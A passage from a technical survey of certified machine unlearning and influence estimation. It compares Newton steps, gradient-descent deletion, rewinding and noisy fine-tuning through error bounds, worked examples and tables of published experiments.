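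They work out what this implies for the size of the error in logistic regression with independent, normally distributed inputs. The number of weights d and the number of removed examples k must both be much smaller than √n, and the length of the best possible model's parameter vector must not grow with d. The table gives the resulting rates without constants or logarithmic factors.

| | Random set of k examples | Worst set of k examples |
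|---|---|---|
| Error of the Newton step | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Gap between Newton step and influence function | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² |

When the gap between the two estimates is much larger than the Newton step's error, it nearly equals the influence function's error. For a random set of k examples and a model with d weights, the gap divided by the Newton step's error is √(d/k) + √(k/d). With 100 weights and one removed example, this ratio is about 10, so the influence function's error is about ten times the Newton step's. With 100 removed examples, the ratio falls to about 2, and it rises again for larger random sets.

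These errors should also be compared with the size of the effect being estimated. Removing k random examples shifts the parameters by an amount of order √(kd)/n, because the examples' gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. As a share of that shift, the Newton step's error is of order √(kd)/n and the influence function's is of order (k + d)/n. For one example, the influence function's relative error is close to d/n, the average leverage in a least-squares model with d weights. With a million examples and 100 weights, the influence function is wrong by roughly 0.01% for a typical example and the Newton step by 0.001%, so an analyst would have little reason to prefer the Newton step. The choice matters when the model has many weights for its number of examples, or when the forget set is a large part of the data.

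The theory covers the length of the error but not its direction, so it doesn't show how much of the error affects a particular prediction. It also assumes normally distributed inputs, which is a deliberate simplification. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the rates for random sets to hold for larger d and k with small changes, but haven't proved it.

### Corrections that keep the influence function's speed

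The influence function remains popular because the same inverse Hessian can be reused for every group, and because its estimate for a group is the sum of its estimates for the members. The Newton step needs a new inverse for each group. Rescaled influence functions, a compromise that Rubinstein and Hopkins introduced in an earlier paper, add up separate Newton steps for each member of the group, and each step takes only order d² operations.

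The sum is almost as accurate as a Newton step for the whole group when the k examples are the worst set, but not when they are a large random set. This is because removing k of n examples also lowers the curvature by a fraction of about k/n, which single removals don't capture. Multiplying the sum by n/(n − k) corrects this. The new paper proves that this "doubly rescaled" version has errors of the same order as the Newton step's for both kinds of set. It was about as good as the Newton step in tests on artificial data with 65,536 examples and 512 weights, and on film reviews with features from a fixed language model. The plain influence function and the singly rescaled one were clearly worse, especially for large removals.

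Adding up single-example estimates still fails when two examples carry the same information. For example, a least-squares model might have two identical training examples, each with a leverage of 0.45. If the influence function estimates a shift of 1 for each copy, the rescaled version gives 1/0.55 for each and about 3.6 for the pair. The true shift is 20, because the two copies together account for 90% of the model's information in that direction. The Newton step for the pair correctly gives 20. Leverages this high are rare when the training set is much larger than the number of weights, as the theory assumes, but near-copies of an unusual document could produce them.

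### When the model has about as many weights as examples

If d grows in proportion to n, the influence function's relative error of (k + d)/n does not shrink as n grows. In least squares without a penalty, a model with half as many weights as examples has an average leverage of 0.5, so the influence function typically gives only half the true effect.

Zou and colleagues (2025) studied Newton steps for certified unlearning under these conditions and bounded the distance between the parameters after one step and the retrained parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins report that this bound is of order √(m³/n) for m removed examples, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the penalty. The bound is small only if m is much smaller than the cube root of n, which is 100 for a million examples. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) also analyses a single noisy Newton step in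 this setting. It argues that an earlier guarantee by Sekhari and colleagues fails there because a quantity assumed to be constant grows with √d.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) simulated sequential removals from logistic models with 600 to 4,800 examples and a quarter as many weights, making as many removals as there were weights. It compared Newton updates with retraining with the same noise added. The loss on new data rose by nearly the same amount for both, and the rise shrank as the number of examples grew. This is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that the noise, rather than the Newton steps, caused most of the rise, though the study doesn't separate their effects.

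### Good predictions on new data are not enough

Sekhari and colleagues (2021) use the same Newton step as Guo and colleagues but add the noise to the parameters after the deletion. The original model doesn't contain that noise, so the noise doesn't cancel when an analyst compares the models before and after deletion. The analyst therefore has to read the parameters before the algorithm adds the noise.

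The noise has to cover the largest error that any dataset could cause, and that error again grows with 1/λ³. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) reduces the noise by using the curvature of the actual retained set instead of a worst-case value. For influence analysis, the same calculation gives a tighter bound on the Newton step's error.

Much of the theory in this area instead concerns how well the model predicts new data after a deletion. The usual measure is excess population risk, the model's average loss on new data minus the lowest average loss that any parameters could give. For Sekhari and colleagues' method, the original limit on this risk was of order m/n plus a term for the noise. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) reduces the first term to 1/n + (m/n)², which is also its limit for full retraining. For a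 thousand removals from a million examples, this lowers the first term from 0.001 to 0.000002, ignoring constants. The paper also shrinks the noise term by squaring it.

The same paper corrects a mistake in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, by Allouah and colleagues. The faulty proof assumes that the average loss on new data has zero slope at the parameters that minimise the loss on the training sample, which generally differ from those that minimise the average loss on new data. Regehr and colleagues' corrected limit is of the same order as the one for retraining, and they note that Allouah and colleagues have since published their own correction.

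None of these results shows that a deletion procedure gives good influence estimates, and Regehr and colleagues' own algorithm would give poor ones when ε is much larger than the number of weights. In that case, with high probability, it returns a model very close to the original one. It has a lower population risk than retraining because it keeps most of the benefit of the useful data in the forget set. But it would show almost no influence for any forget set, like a differentially private procedure that returns the trained model unchanged. It wouldn't save any work either, since it also fits a model to the retained set.

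### Forget sets that are not random

Influence analysis usually concerns related examples, such as twelve documents about one drug, rather than random ones. Removing them changes the mix of topics in the data. Guo and Cao argue that a single Newton step becomes unreliable under such a shift, because the new minimum is further from the old one and the curvature changes more between them. The error bound then grows, and so does the noise needed for certification.

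A newer method takes several Newton steps, each with a maximum length. It accepts a step only if the loss falls by about as much as the quadratic approximation predicts, and otherwise tries a shorter one. After a biased deletion from MNIST, Guo and colleagues' single step left a small network's accuracy score 3.94 points below that of retraining, while the newer method left it 1.37 points below. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 9.28 points with an earlier Newton method for networks and 3.15 with the newer one. These tests used neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, and the scores include the effect of the noise, so they don't show how much worse the step itself becomes in a convex model.

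Rubinstein and Hopkins' rates for the worst set suggest that the Newton step is reliable for small groups. If k is no larger than d, its error for the worst set is of the same order as for a random one. Twelve documents are few compared with the hundreds of weights in most linear models, so their similarity alone shouldn't make the step inaccurate if the other conditions hold.

One Newton step is less accurate when the removed group is large and biased. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 patients had complications. Ten patients chosen at random would include about two with complications, so removing them would leave the predicted risk at about 0.2. If the company instead removes ten patients who all had complications, retraining lowers the log-odds by 0.693, but one Newton step lowers them by only 0.556. A second step, using the gradient and Hessian at the new point, brings the total to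 0.686, within about 1% of retraining. The remaining gradient bounds the error, so the company can check it after each step and stop once the bound is small compared with the influence.

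## Continuing gradient descent on the retained data

A Newton step uses the Hessian, which has d² entries for a model with d weights, while the gradient has only d. Neel and colleagues therefore based their deletion method, Descent-to-Delete, on ordinary gradient descent. It starts from the trained model, takes more training steps on the retained set alone, and adds noise at the end. The trained model is a good starting point because removing a few examples hardly moves the minimum of the loss. But starting there saves much less computation compared with retraining than such a small shift suggests.

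### How far the minimum moves

The method requires a strongly convex loss, meaning that the average training loss curves upward by at least λ > 0 in every direction, at all parameter values. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to a convex loss guarantees this. We also assume that no single example's gradient is longer than L.

At the old minimum, the retained set's gradients add up to minus those of the k removed examples, so their average has length at most kL/(n − k). Dividing by the minimum curvature λ, as with the gradient that remains after a Newton step, shows that the new minimum is no further away than

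kL/(λ(n − k))

which is about kL/(λn) when k is small. Neel and colleagues prove a limit of 2L/(λn) for one example and Regehr and colleagues use 2kL/(λ(n − k)) for a group, both twice what this argument gives.

### How many steps it takes

Let M be the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the step size is 1/M, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 1 − λ/M. Getting from a distance s to a distance τ then takes about

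(M/λ) · ln(s/τ)

steps. Take L = 1, M = 1, λ = 0.01, n = 100,000 and k = 10, with a target distance of 0.001. Each step removes at least 1% of the remaining distance. The old model is at most 0.01 from the new minimum, so it has to get ten times closer, which takes about 230 steps.

A fresh start can be much further from the minimum, but the gradient there has length at most 1, so the distance is at most L/λ = 100. Reducing that to 0.001 takes about 1,150 steps. The old model starts 10,000 times closer but still needs about a fifth as many steps, because each step shrinks the remaining distance by about 1%, however large that distance is.

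With the looser limit of 0.02 on the shift, the number of steps needed from the old model rises to about 300, and the saving over retraining falls to just under fourfold. A better optimiser doesn't change this ratio. Neel and colleagues' step size, 2/(M + λ), roughly halves the number of steps for both deletion and retraining. Regehr and colleagues note that accelerated gradient descent replaces the factor M/λ with its square root, which also speeds up both equally.

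### The precision an influence estimate needs

A fixed target distance can mislead an analyst. Removing a single example in this setting moves the minimum by at most 0.001, so the old model already meets the target. The method could therefore return the old model unchanged, which would give an estimated influence of zero.

The analyst should therefore set the target as a fraction r of the shift. The old model's distance from the new minimum is exactly the shift, so T steps leave a relative error of at most (1 − λ/M)^T, whatever the size of the shift. An error of 10% takes about 230 steps, 1% about 460 and 0.1% about 690. If the shift is as large as the limit allows, and retraining starts from a distance of L/λ, retraining to the same precision takes longer by a factor of

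1 + ln(n/k)/ln(1/r)

The table gives this factor for 100,000 training examples.

| Examples removed | Error of 10% | Error of 1% | Error of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

With a billion training examples, the saving for one removal at 10% error would still be only tenfold. Most examples move the minimum by less than the limit, which increases the saving slightly. If the shift is a thousand times smaller, the factor in the top left corner rises from 6 to 9.

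Measuring such small shifts also requires the company to have trained the original model very close to the minimum. If training stopped 0.01 short, the extra steps would mostly finish that training, and the analyst would mistake the improvement for the influence of the deleted data. The analyst can again control for this with an empty deletion, here the same number of extra steps on the full training set. One control run is enough for all forget sets.

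Each step also computes a gradient for every retained example, so the 230 steps require 23 million gradient computations for one removal. A Newton step that removes one example from a linear model takes on the order of d² operations once the inverse Hessian is in memory. Gradient descent is therefore the better choice mainly when the Hessian is too large to store or invert.

### What certification noise adds to the count

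A stronger certificate requires more noise at the same distance from the minimum, so a company that wants an accurate published model must first get closer to it. Suppose the model in the example has 784 weights, δ is 0.0001, and the noise vector should have a length of about 0.001. With the standard Gaussian formula and ε = 1, gradient descent must get within 0.000008 of the minimum.

| | Steps from the old model |
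|---|---|
| No noise, distance of 0.001 | 230 |
| ε = 1 | 710 |
| ε = 0.1 | 940 |
| ε = 0.01 | 1,170 |

Plain retraining needs no noise and gets within 0.001 in 1,150 steps. At ε = 0.01, the company would do better to retrain. The number of steps saved is about

(M/λ) · ln(εn/(ck√d)), where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

so it shrinks with a stricter ε, a larger forget set or more weights. Neel and colleagues find the same dependence for single deletions, with a saving of order log(εn/√d).

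An analyst inside the company can skip the noise and stop at 230 steps, but outsiders see only the published models, which include the noise. Neel and colleagues show that the models published before and after a deletion together satisfy differential privacy with limits of 2ε and 2δ. An outsider would estimate influence by comparing these two models, so when ε is small, the method hides small influences from them.

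The company can keep the noise-free parameters secret and start later deletions from them. The error then stays bounded however many deletions follow, because each round of steps also shrinks the error left by earlier rounds. In Guo and colleagues' Newton method, however, the errors add up. Neel and colleagues also give a version that keeps no secret copy and starts each deletion from the noisy published model, so it needs extra steps to recover from the noise.

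### Convex losses without a minimum curvature

If a loss is convex but nearly flat in some direction, removing one example can move the minimum a long way. Neel and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the minimum stable but also moves it away from the minimum of the original loss. For a fixed number of steps per deletion, their upper bound on the excess training loss shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), compared with n^(−2) for a strongly convex loss. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 100.

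Another of their algorithms draws a random sample of the training set with replacement, splits it into parts, trains a model on each and averages the parameters. After a deletion, it updates only the models whose parts have changed. With 100,000 examples in about 316 parts, 230 steps on one part take fewer gradient computations than a single pass over the full training set. Most of that saving comes from the splitting, as in SISA. The analyst again measures influence in a different model from one trained on all the data. In any one draw of 100,000, about 37% of the examples don't appear and so have no influence.

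### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Descending from the final model works well if training has converged, but many companies stop training before then. Suppose training in the example starts at distance 100 from the minimum and stops after 500 steps, when the distance is at most 0.66. Another 230 steps could move the parameters by 0.59, nearly 60 times as far as removing ten examples can move the minimum. Comparing against a control run on the full data would cancel most of this movement, but the comparison would measure influence in a model trained for 730 steps rather than 500.

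*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) compares Descent-to-Delete with Rewind-to-Delete, which goes back to a saved checkpoint and repeats the rest of training on the retained set. In the example, the company would go back to step 270 and take the last 230 steps again. The total is still 500 steps, as in retraining.

The forget set's effect on the checkpoint fades as training continues on the retained data. Leaving out ten examples changes the average gradient by at most 2kL/n, or 0.0002. Each of the first 270 steps shrinks the existing gap between the original run and a retraining run by 1% and adds at most 0.0002, so the gap never exceeds 0.02. Over the last 230 steps, both runs use the same data, and the gap shrinks to at most 0.002.

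Mu and Klabjan prove that, for strongly convex losses and a fixed amount of noise, the number of steps to repeat levels off as training gets longer, and they describe the advantage over retraining as potentially infinite. In the example, repeating about 300 steps brings the gap below 0.001 however long training was. Rewinding would be 33 times faster than repeating a full training run of 10,000 steps. But 1,150 steps would have reached that precision, so most of the speedup comes from comparing rewinding with an unnecessarily long training run.

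They also point out that descending from the final model isn't guaranteed to beat retraining if the original starting point was already close to the minimum. Rewinding always takes fewer steps than retraining because it repeats only part of training. In their analysis, descending gives tighter guarantees for strongly convex losses, while rewinding suits other losses better.

### Mini-batches and noise at every step

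Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Mu and Klabjan extend both methods to this case. Their proof pairs the deletion run with a retraining run so that both draw the same batches as far as possible, which limits the average distance between the two runs.

A certificate based on a limit on the average distance requires much more noise, because the distance could occasionally be far above average. One of their formulas has an extra factor of 1/√δ, which is 100 for δ = 0.0001. An analyst can use the pairing without adding the noise. If both runs use the same batches except where a removed example would appear, most of the randomness cancels when the analyst compares them.

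Langevin methods add noise at every step instead of once at the end. Two such runs on the same data gradually approach the same distribution over models, even if one started from a model trained on the forget set. Mu and Klabjan credit Chien and colleagues (2024) with two versions, one using full gradients and the other using mini-batches. As in Guo and colleagues' method, the original training must also include noise.

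For a strongly convex loss, the earlier step count also applies to the full-gradient version. If both runs use the same noise draws, the noise cancels in the difference between them, and each step shrinks the gap by 1%. A gap of 0.01 from ten removed examples takes about 230 steps to fall to 0.001, and a gap of 0.1 from a hundred takes about 460. Without shared draws, the noise builds up, and its standard deviation in the flattest direction settles at about seven times that of a single draw.

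| Method | Gradients | Starts from | Noise | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent-to-Delete | Full | Final model | At the end | Strongly convex, or convex with a penalty |
| Descent-to-Delete | Mini-batch | Final model | At the end | Strongly convex |
| Rewind-to-Delete | Full | Checkpoint | At the end | Non-convex |
| Rewind-to-Delete | Mini-batch | Checkpoint | At the end | Strongly convex, convex and non-convex |
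| Langevin | Full | Final model | At every step | Non-convex |
| Langevin | Mini-batch | Final model | At every step | Convex |

### When deletion can't beat retraining

Regehr and colleagues also describe the gain from starting at the old model as only logarithmic. A better algorithm might gain more, so it matters whether some limit applies to every algorithm. *When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) gives the first upper and lower bounds on the computation that deletion requires, comparing the best possible deletion method with full retraining on the hardest strongly convex loss.

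Van Waerebeke and colleagues find three possible outcomes, depending on the number of weights, the number of examples to forget and the strictness of the certificate. In some cases, no method can delete the examples with less computation than retraining. In others, adding noise to the old model is enough, which takes almost no computation. Between these extremes, deletion can take much less computation than retraining.

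Descent-to-Delete behaves similarly in the example. At ε = 0.01 it takes longer than retraining, and with a loose enough certificate it could add noise without taking any gradient steps. The resulting model would be as useless for influence analysis as a differentially private model returned unchanged.

The negative result is for the worst-case loss, and a company's actual loss may be easier. The result also assumes that the deletion method has no access to the forget set. That is realistic for a company that has already erased a customer's data, but an analyst normally has the forget set. A Newton step can use the forget set's gradients and a stored Hessian to avoid going through the retained data again, so the bounds don't rule out large savings in computation for an analyst.

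Unusual examples are another obstacle. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* shows that when the forget set differs greatly from the retained set, deletion can take longer than retraining, even if the forget set contains only one example. The limit on the shift suggests why. No gradient in the running example is longer than 1, but removing an outlier with a gradient of length 200,000 could move the minimum by 200. The old model would then be further from the new minimum than a fresh start at distance 100. Such outliers are often the examples an analyst most wants to test. The paper also proposes a more robust version of noisy gradient descent that spreads the computation over many deletions.

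Many questions remain open even for convex losses. Regehr and colleagues ask whether an algorithm can reach the best possible accuracy on new data without a full pass over the dataset. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls the fundamental limits of unlearning "largely unknown" and notes that most of the theory covers convex losses with few parameters.

### Checking a deletion in one pass

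An outsider can also use the remaining gradient, which bounds the error of a Newton step, to check a deletion without repeating it. Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that the company has deleted ten examples, and the company hands over the parameters it had before adding noise. If the average gradient on the retained set has length at most 0.00001, the parameters are within 0.001 of the retrained minimum. Checking this takes 100,000 gradient computations, compared with 23 million for the deletion and 115 million for retraining. The check works whether the company used gradient descent, a Newton step or some other method.

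For a certificate, the regulator must also confirm that the company added the right amount of noise and drew it at random. Otherwise the company could choose noise that moves the model back towards the old one.

Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, use both checks to verify differentially private training, and say that the technique applies directly to approximate unlearning. Their training algorithm solves about log₂ n problems in turn, each on a separate part of the data and with a stronger penalty than the last, and adds noise to each solution. A verifier needs to check only n gradients and d⌈log₂ n⌉ random draws. The fastest known training algorithms for general convex losses need many more gradients, of order n^1.5 or n²/√d, whichever is smaller.

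The verifier in this scheme never sees the data or the model. The company uses cryptographic proofs to show that it computed the gradients and drew the noise correctly. These proofs make the check much slower than an ordinary pass over the data. For a logistic regression on data the size of MNIST, the check took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method that verified nearly all of the training.

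A regulator can't replace this with tests of the finished system. Bell and colleagues prove that a company could hide a trigger in a training procedure so that a secret digital signature makes the procedure reveal its data. To anyone without the key, its results would look the same as those of a private procedure.

Like retraining, the check can't reveal a near-copy of a deleted document that is still in the retained set.

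Checking an influence estimate is simpler than certifying unlearning because it doesn't require noise. An auditor with access to the data computes the gradient of the full loss at the original parameters and the gradient of the retained set's loss at the new ones, which takes two passes over the data. If the loss is strongly convex, the size of each gradient limits how far the parameters can be from the exact minimum. For a logistic regression whose inputs have length at most 1, a distance of 0.001 in the parameters changes a predicted probability by at most 0.00025. If both models are within that distance of their exact minima, the estimated change in the probability is correct to within 0.0005. Without strong convexity this guarantee is lost, and a neural network can have a tiny gradient and still be far from the retrained model.

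## Certificates for deep neural networks

Even a network with two weights shows why the proofs for convex losses don't carry over to neural networks. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, so its prediction for an input of 1 is ab. The training set has ten examples, all with an input of 1. Nine have a target of 0.9 and one has a target of 1.9. The average target is 1, so any weights with ab = 1 minimise the squared error.

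Depending on the seed, a model that multiplies its input by two weights may end training with weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (−1, −1). All three pairs make the same predictions, so the distance between two sets of weights doesn't reliably show how differently they behave. The same is true of large networks, where swapping two units in a layer, together with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A deletion procedure therefore has no single set of retrained parameters to approximate.

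Suppose training ended at (1, 1) and the company deletes the example with the target of 1.9. The retained set's average loss is (ab − 0.9)², and its Hessian at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 4.2 and −0.2, which are the curvatures in two directions. The loss curves upward when both weights change together and downward when one rises as the other falls. A Newton step divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature there, so a negative curvature sends the step uphill and a curvature near zero makes it very large. In this example the gradient lies entirely in the first direction, and the step changes ab from 1 to 0.907, close to the correct 0.9. In a large network, the gradient usually has some component in every direction with negative or near-zero curvature.

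Proofs for convex losses bound the distance to the retrained parameters by dividing by the smallest curvature, so that bound also fails when the smallest curvature is zero or negative.

### The damped Newton step

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, make the Newton step safer by adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

θ − (H₋S + λI)⁻¹g

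Here g is the gradient of the average loss on the retained set, H₋S is the Hessian of that loss, and I is the identity matrix. A large enough λ makes the curvature positive in every direction. Training also limits the length of the parameter vector to at most C, so the original and retrained parameter vectors can be at most 2C apart.

Inverting the Hessian of a large network is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues approximate the step with 1,000 rounds of a recursion, each multiplying a vector by a Hessian computed from a small sample of the data. On a small MNIST network, this was 470 times faster than solving with the full Hessian.

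With an exact inverse, they prove that the distance to the retrained parameters is at most

2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min)

where M limits how fast the Hessian changes and λ_min is the smallest curvature. Unfortunately, this is larger than 2C unless λ_min is larger than MC, which is unrealistic for a neural network. Since 2C is already the greatest possible distance between the original and retrained networks, a company that returned the original model unchanged would have a better guarantee.

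The measurements point the same way. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with C = 20, so that 2C = 40, Zhang and colleagues report these distances:

| λ | Calculated limit | Measured distance to the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

At λ = 10,000 the step is almost zero, so 26.17 must be close to the distance between the original and retrained networks. The longer steps at smaller λ did not bring the parameters any closer to those of the retrained network.

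The calculated limits also appear too low. The current version of the paper corrects an error in the theorem that covers the recursion, but the reported limits match the uncorrected formula. Fitting that formula to the reported values suggests that the corrected limit stays above 2,700, however large λ is.

The company also cannot compute the constants for a real network. Zhang and colleagues set M to 1 and λ_min to 0 by hand, and acknowledge that the resulting ε can be imprecise. Their theorem requires λ to exceed the largest curvature, which they estimated at about 12 for the MNIST network, but they used λ = 1 for it. They report ε between 100 and 5,000, with δ between 0.1 and 1. For the two larger networks, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001. With a distance limit of 40, the paper's noise formula would then give an ε of about 90,000 at δ = 0.1.

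Two other methods restrain the length of the step. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) adds a penalty on the cube of the step's length, so the damping grows with the step. It warns that Newton's method may not converge if the retrained parameters are far away. Guo and Cao limit the length of each step, so they need a smoothness constant only for the region around the current parameters. In practice they estimate this constant from a few Hessian-vector products, so it is not a proven bound.

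### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues add enough noise to hide the forget set's influence, rather than estimating the retrained parameters. Their method first shortens the parameter vector to length C₀ if it is longer. It then takes T training steps on the retained set. In each step, it shortens the gradient to length at most C₁, multiplies it by the learning rate γ and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. Finally, it repairs the network by fine-tuning it on the retained set without noise.

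The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one from the original network and one from a retrained network. They start at most 2C₀ apart, and each step can add at most 2γC₁ to the gap, because neither gradient is longer than C₁. The noise in each step can hide part of the gap. Spreading the gap over T steps requires less noise per step, because the privacy loss grows with the square of the distance hidden at each step. The certificate holds if the noise has variance

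σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

This idea comes from work on differential privacy, where it is called privacy amplification. The formula doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, so the loss need not be convex or even smooth. The company chooses every number in the formula, so it can compute the certificate for any network, which is a major advantage over methods that need the curvature of the loss.

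The experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. With a random 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, unlearning on a network with 20,000 parameters took 23 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. To reach 40%, it took 10 instead of 18. The advantage shrank as the available computation grew, and Koloskova and colleagues say that full retraining may still be best when there is enough computing power.

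Another experiment used a frozen ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on public photographs, and applied the method only to a new three-layer network on top. On CIFAR-100, the method took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy, compared with 34 for retraining. A differentially private version never exceeded 20%, even with ε = 50. The certificate covers the combined network because the frozen part was not trained on the forget set, but it wouldn't if the public photographs included any of the deleted images.

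### How much of the original network survives

The settings for one CIFAR-10 run suggest that very little of the original network survives the noisy steps. This run used a version of the method with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 50, each step halves them. After 30 steps, the original parameters have shrunk by a factor of about a billion, from a length of at most 20 to at most 0.00000002. The gradients contribute a length of at most 0.2, and the noise contributes about 41.

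Accuracy collapsed during these steps but recovered quickly in fine-tuning, overtaking that of the retrained network within about one epoch. Koloskova and colleagues attribute this to useful information left in the parameters, but the network was close to a fresh random start by the calculation above. The faster recovery may instead have come from a better scale for the random starting weights.

A theoretical argument by Dolgova and Stich, in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, supports this doubt. The certificate covers any two starting networks, including a random one. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning from the trained network misses its accuracy target in 1% of runs. At ε = 1, the same procedure from a random network misses the target in at most about 2.7% of runs. The company could therefore retrain from scratch with this procedure in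 the same number of steps, so unlearning saves steps only compared with a slower way of retraining. At ε = 50, the argument no longer rules out a real saving, but the certificate also no longer limits the error of an influence estimate.

An audit attacks the deletion procedure and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success, which gives a lower bound on ε, whereas a proof gives an upper bound. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) audited another version of Koloskova and colleagues' method, which shortens the whole parameter vector at every step. On CIFAR-100, the audit found no trace of the forget set when the certified ε was 1, 10 or 100,000, both after the first noisy step and after 50 epochs.

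The true privacy loss may therefore be far below the certified limit, but the settings make the result unsurprising. At ε = 1, the procedure shortened the parameter vector to a length of 0.2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each parameter. The noise vector is then typically longer than the shortened parameter vector in any network with more than four parameters. At ε = 100,000, this holds for any network with more than about 50,000 parameters. The noise probably also destroyed most of what the network had learned from the retained set.

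### Noise in one block at a time

In larger networks, the damage can persist through further training. When Dolgova and Stich applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, an image transformer with about 5.5 million parameters, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

The first of their method's two changes is to divide the parameter space into k blocks of random, mutually perpendicular directions. The method takes two noisy steps in one block while everything else stays fixed, then moves to the next. After covering every block, it fine-tunes the whole network. Each direction still receives noise of the same strength, but each step disturbs only 1/k of the directions.

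The second change replaces the limit of 2C₀ on the initial gap with a measured distance, Δ. Dolgova and Stich train ten pairs of networks, using the same seeds and batch order within each pair. One network is trained on the full data, and the other is trained with retained examples in place of the forget set. They then set Δ to a conservative value, such as a high quantile of the ten distances between paired networks. For a random 10% deletion, they used Δ = 0.25 for ViT-Tiny and Δ = 50 for a ResNet-18.

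With four blocks and ε = 50, ViT-Tiny's accuracy fell to 41.7% during the noisy steps, then recovered to 89.9%. When one digit was deleted from MNIST at ε = 75, a fully connected network with 4.4 million parameters reached 88.1% test accuracy with the new method, compared with 89.3% for retraining and 14.2% for ordinary noisy fine-tuning.

This is a large improvement in accuracy, but the certificate now depends on a statistical estimate. If all ten pairs are within Δ, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of pairs would exceed it. The probability of exceeding Δ has to be added to δ, which is nominally 0.00001. Showing with the same confidence that this probability is as small as δ would take about 300,000 pairs, all within Δ. Even ten pairs require 20 training runs, which are worthwhile only if the company can reuse Δ for many similar deletions.

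The value for ViT-Tiny also looks low. In its first step, the AdamW optimiser changes each parameter by about the learning rate, 0.0003, which gives a step of length 0.7 across 5.5 million parameters. Two runs that differ in a tenth of their data would have to make nearly identical updates to finish within 0.25 of each other. Dolgova and Stich show how to recalculate the certificate for a larger Δ without repeating the deletion. If the true distance were ten times as large, their formula would raise ε from 50 to about 2,300.

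### Rewinding when small differences can grow

Mu and Klabjan also prove a certificate for Rewind-to-Delete that covers non-convex losses and mini-batch training. This method repeats the end of training from a saved checkpoint. Unlike the certificate for noisy fine-tuning, this one compares the result with actual retraining plus noise, which they consider a stronger guarantee.

The proof requires a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes at a limited rate. Common networks whose activation functions have sharp corners don't meet this requirement. For networks that do, the limit is hard to compute, and the company needs to know it to set the noise. Koloskova and colleagues object that the noise in an earlier version of the method grows exponentially with this limit.

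The exponential arises because differences between training runs can compound. With a strongly convex loss, each training step brings two runs on the same data closer together, but with a non-convex loss it can push them apart. Suppose the gap between two runs can grow by 1% per step, and leaving ten of 100,000 examples out of one run adds at most 0.000002 to the gap at each step. After 1,000 steps, the gap could be 4.2. If the company goes back to the end of the first step and repeats the other 999 without those ten examples, the gap could still be 0.04, because the initial difference of 0.000002 can grow about 20,000-fold. In the worst case, only retraining from the beginning removes the forget set's effect.

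Actual training probably amplifies differences much less than this, but the proof has to allow for that much. Rewinding still worked better than continuing from the final model in Mu and Klabjan's experiments when the loss was not convex. The gradient may be close to zero at the final model, so further training would hardly change it.

### The largest certified networks

The table compares the main experiments. For noisy fine-tuning, the time is the number of epochs needed to reach the stated accuracy, as a fraction of the number needed for retraining. The times for the block method exclude the 20 training runs used to measure Δ.

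| Method | Network and data | Removed | ε | δ | Original accuracy | Retrained accuracy | Accuracy after deletion | Time, as a share of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped Newton | Three-layer network, MNIST | 1,000 images | 100–5,000 | 0.1–1 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 97.4% | under 10% |
| Damped Newton | All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 images | 100–5,000 | 0.1–1 | 83.0% | 82.4% | 83.0% | under 10% |
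| Damped Newton | ResNet-18, house numbers | 1,000 images | 100–5,000 | 0.1–1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.9% | under 10% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 20,000 parameters, CIFAR-10 | random 10% | 1 | 0.00001 | – | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Three layers on a frozen ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | – | 1 | 0.00001 | – | 60% | 60% | 94% |
| Noise in blocks | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | random 10% | 50 | 0.00001 | 88% | – | 89.9% | about 3% of the steps |
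| Noise in blocks | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | one class | 165,000 | 0.001 | – | 85.3% | 83.8% | 2% |

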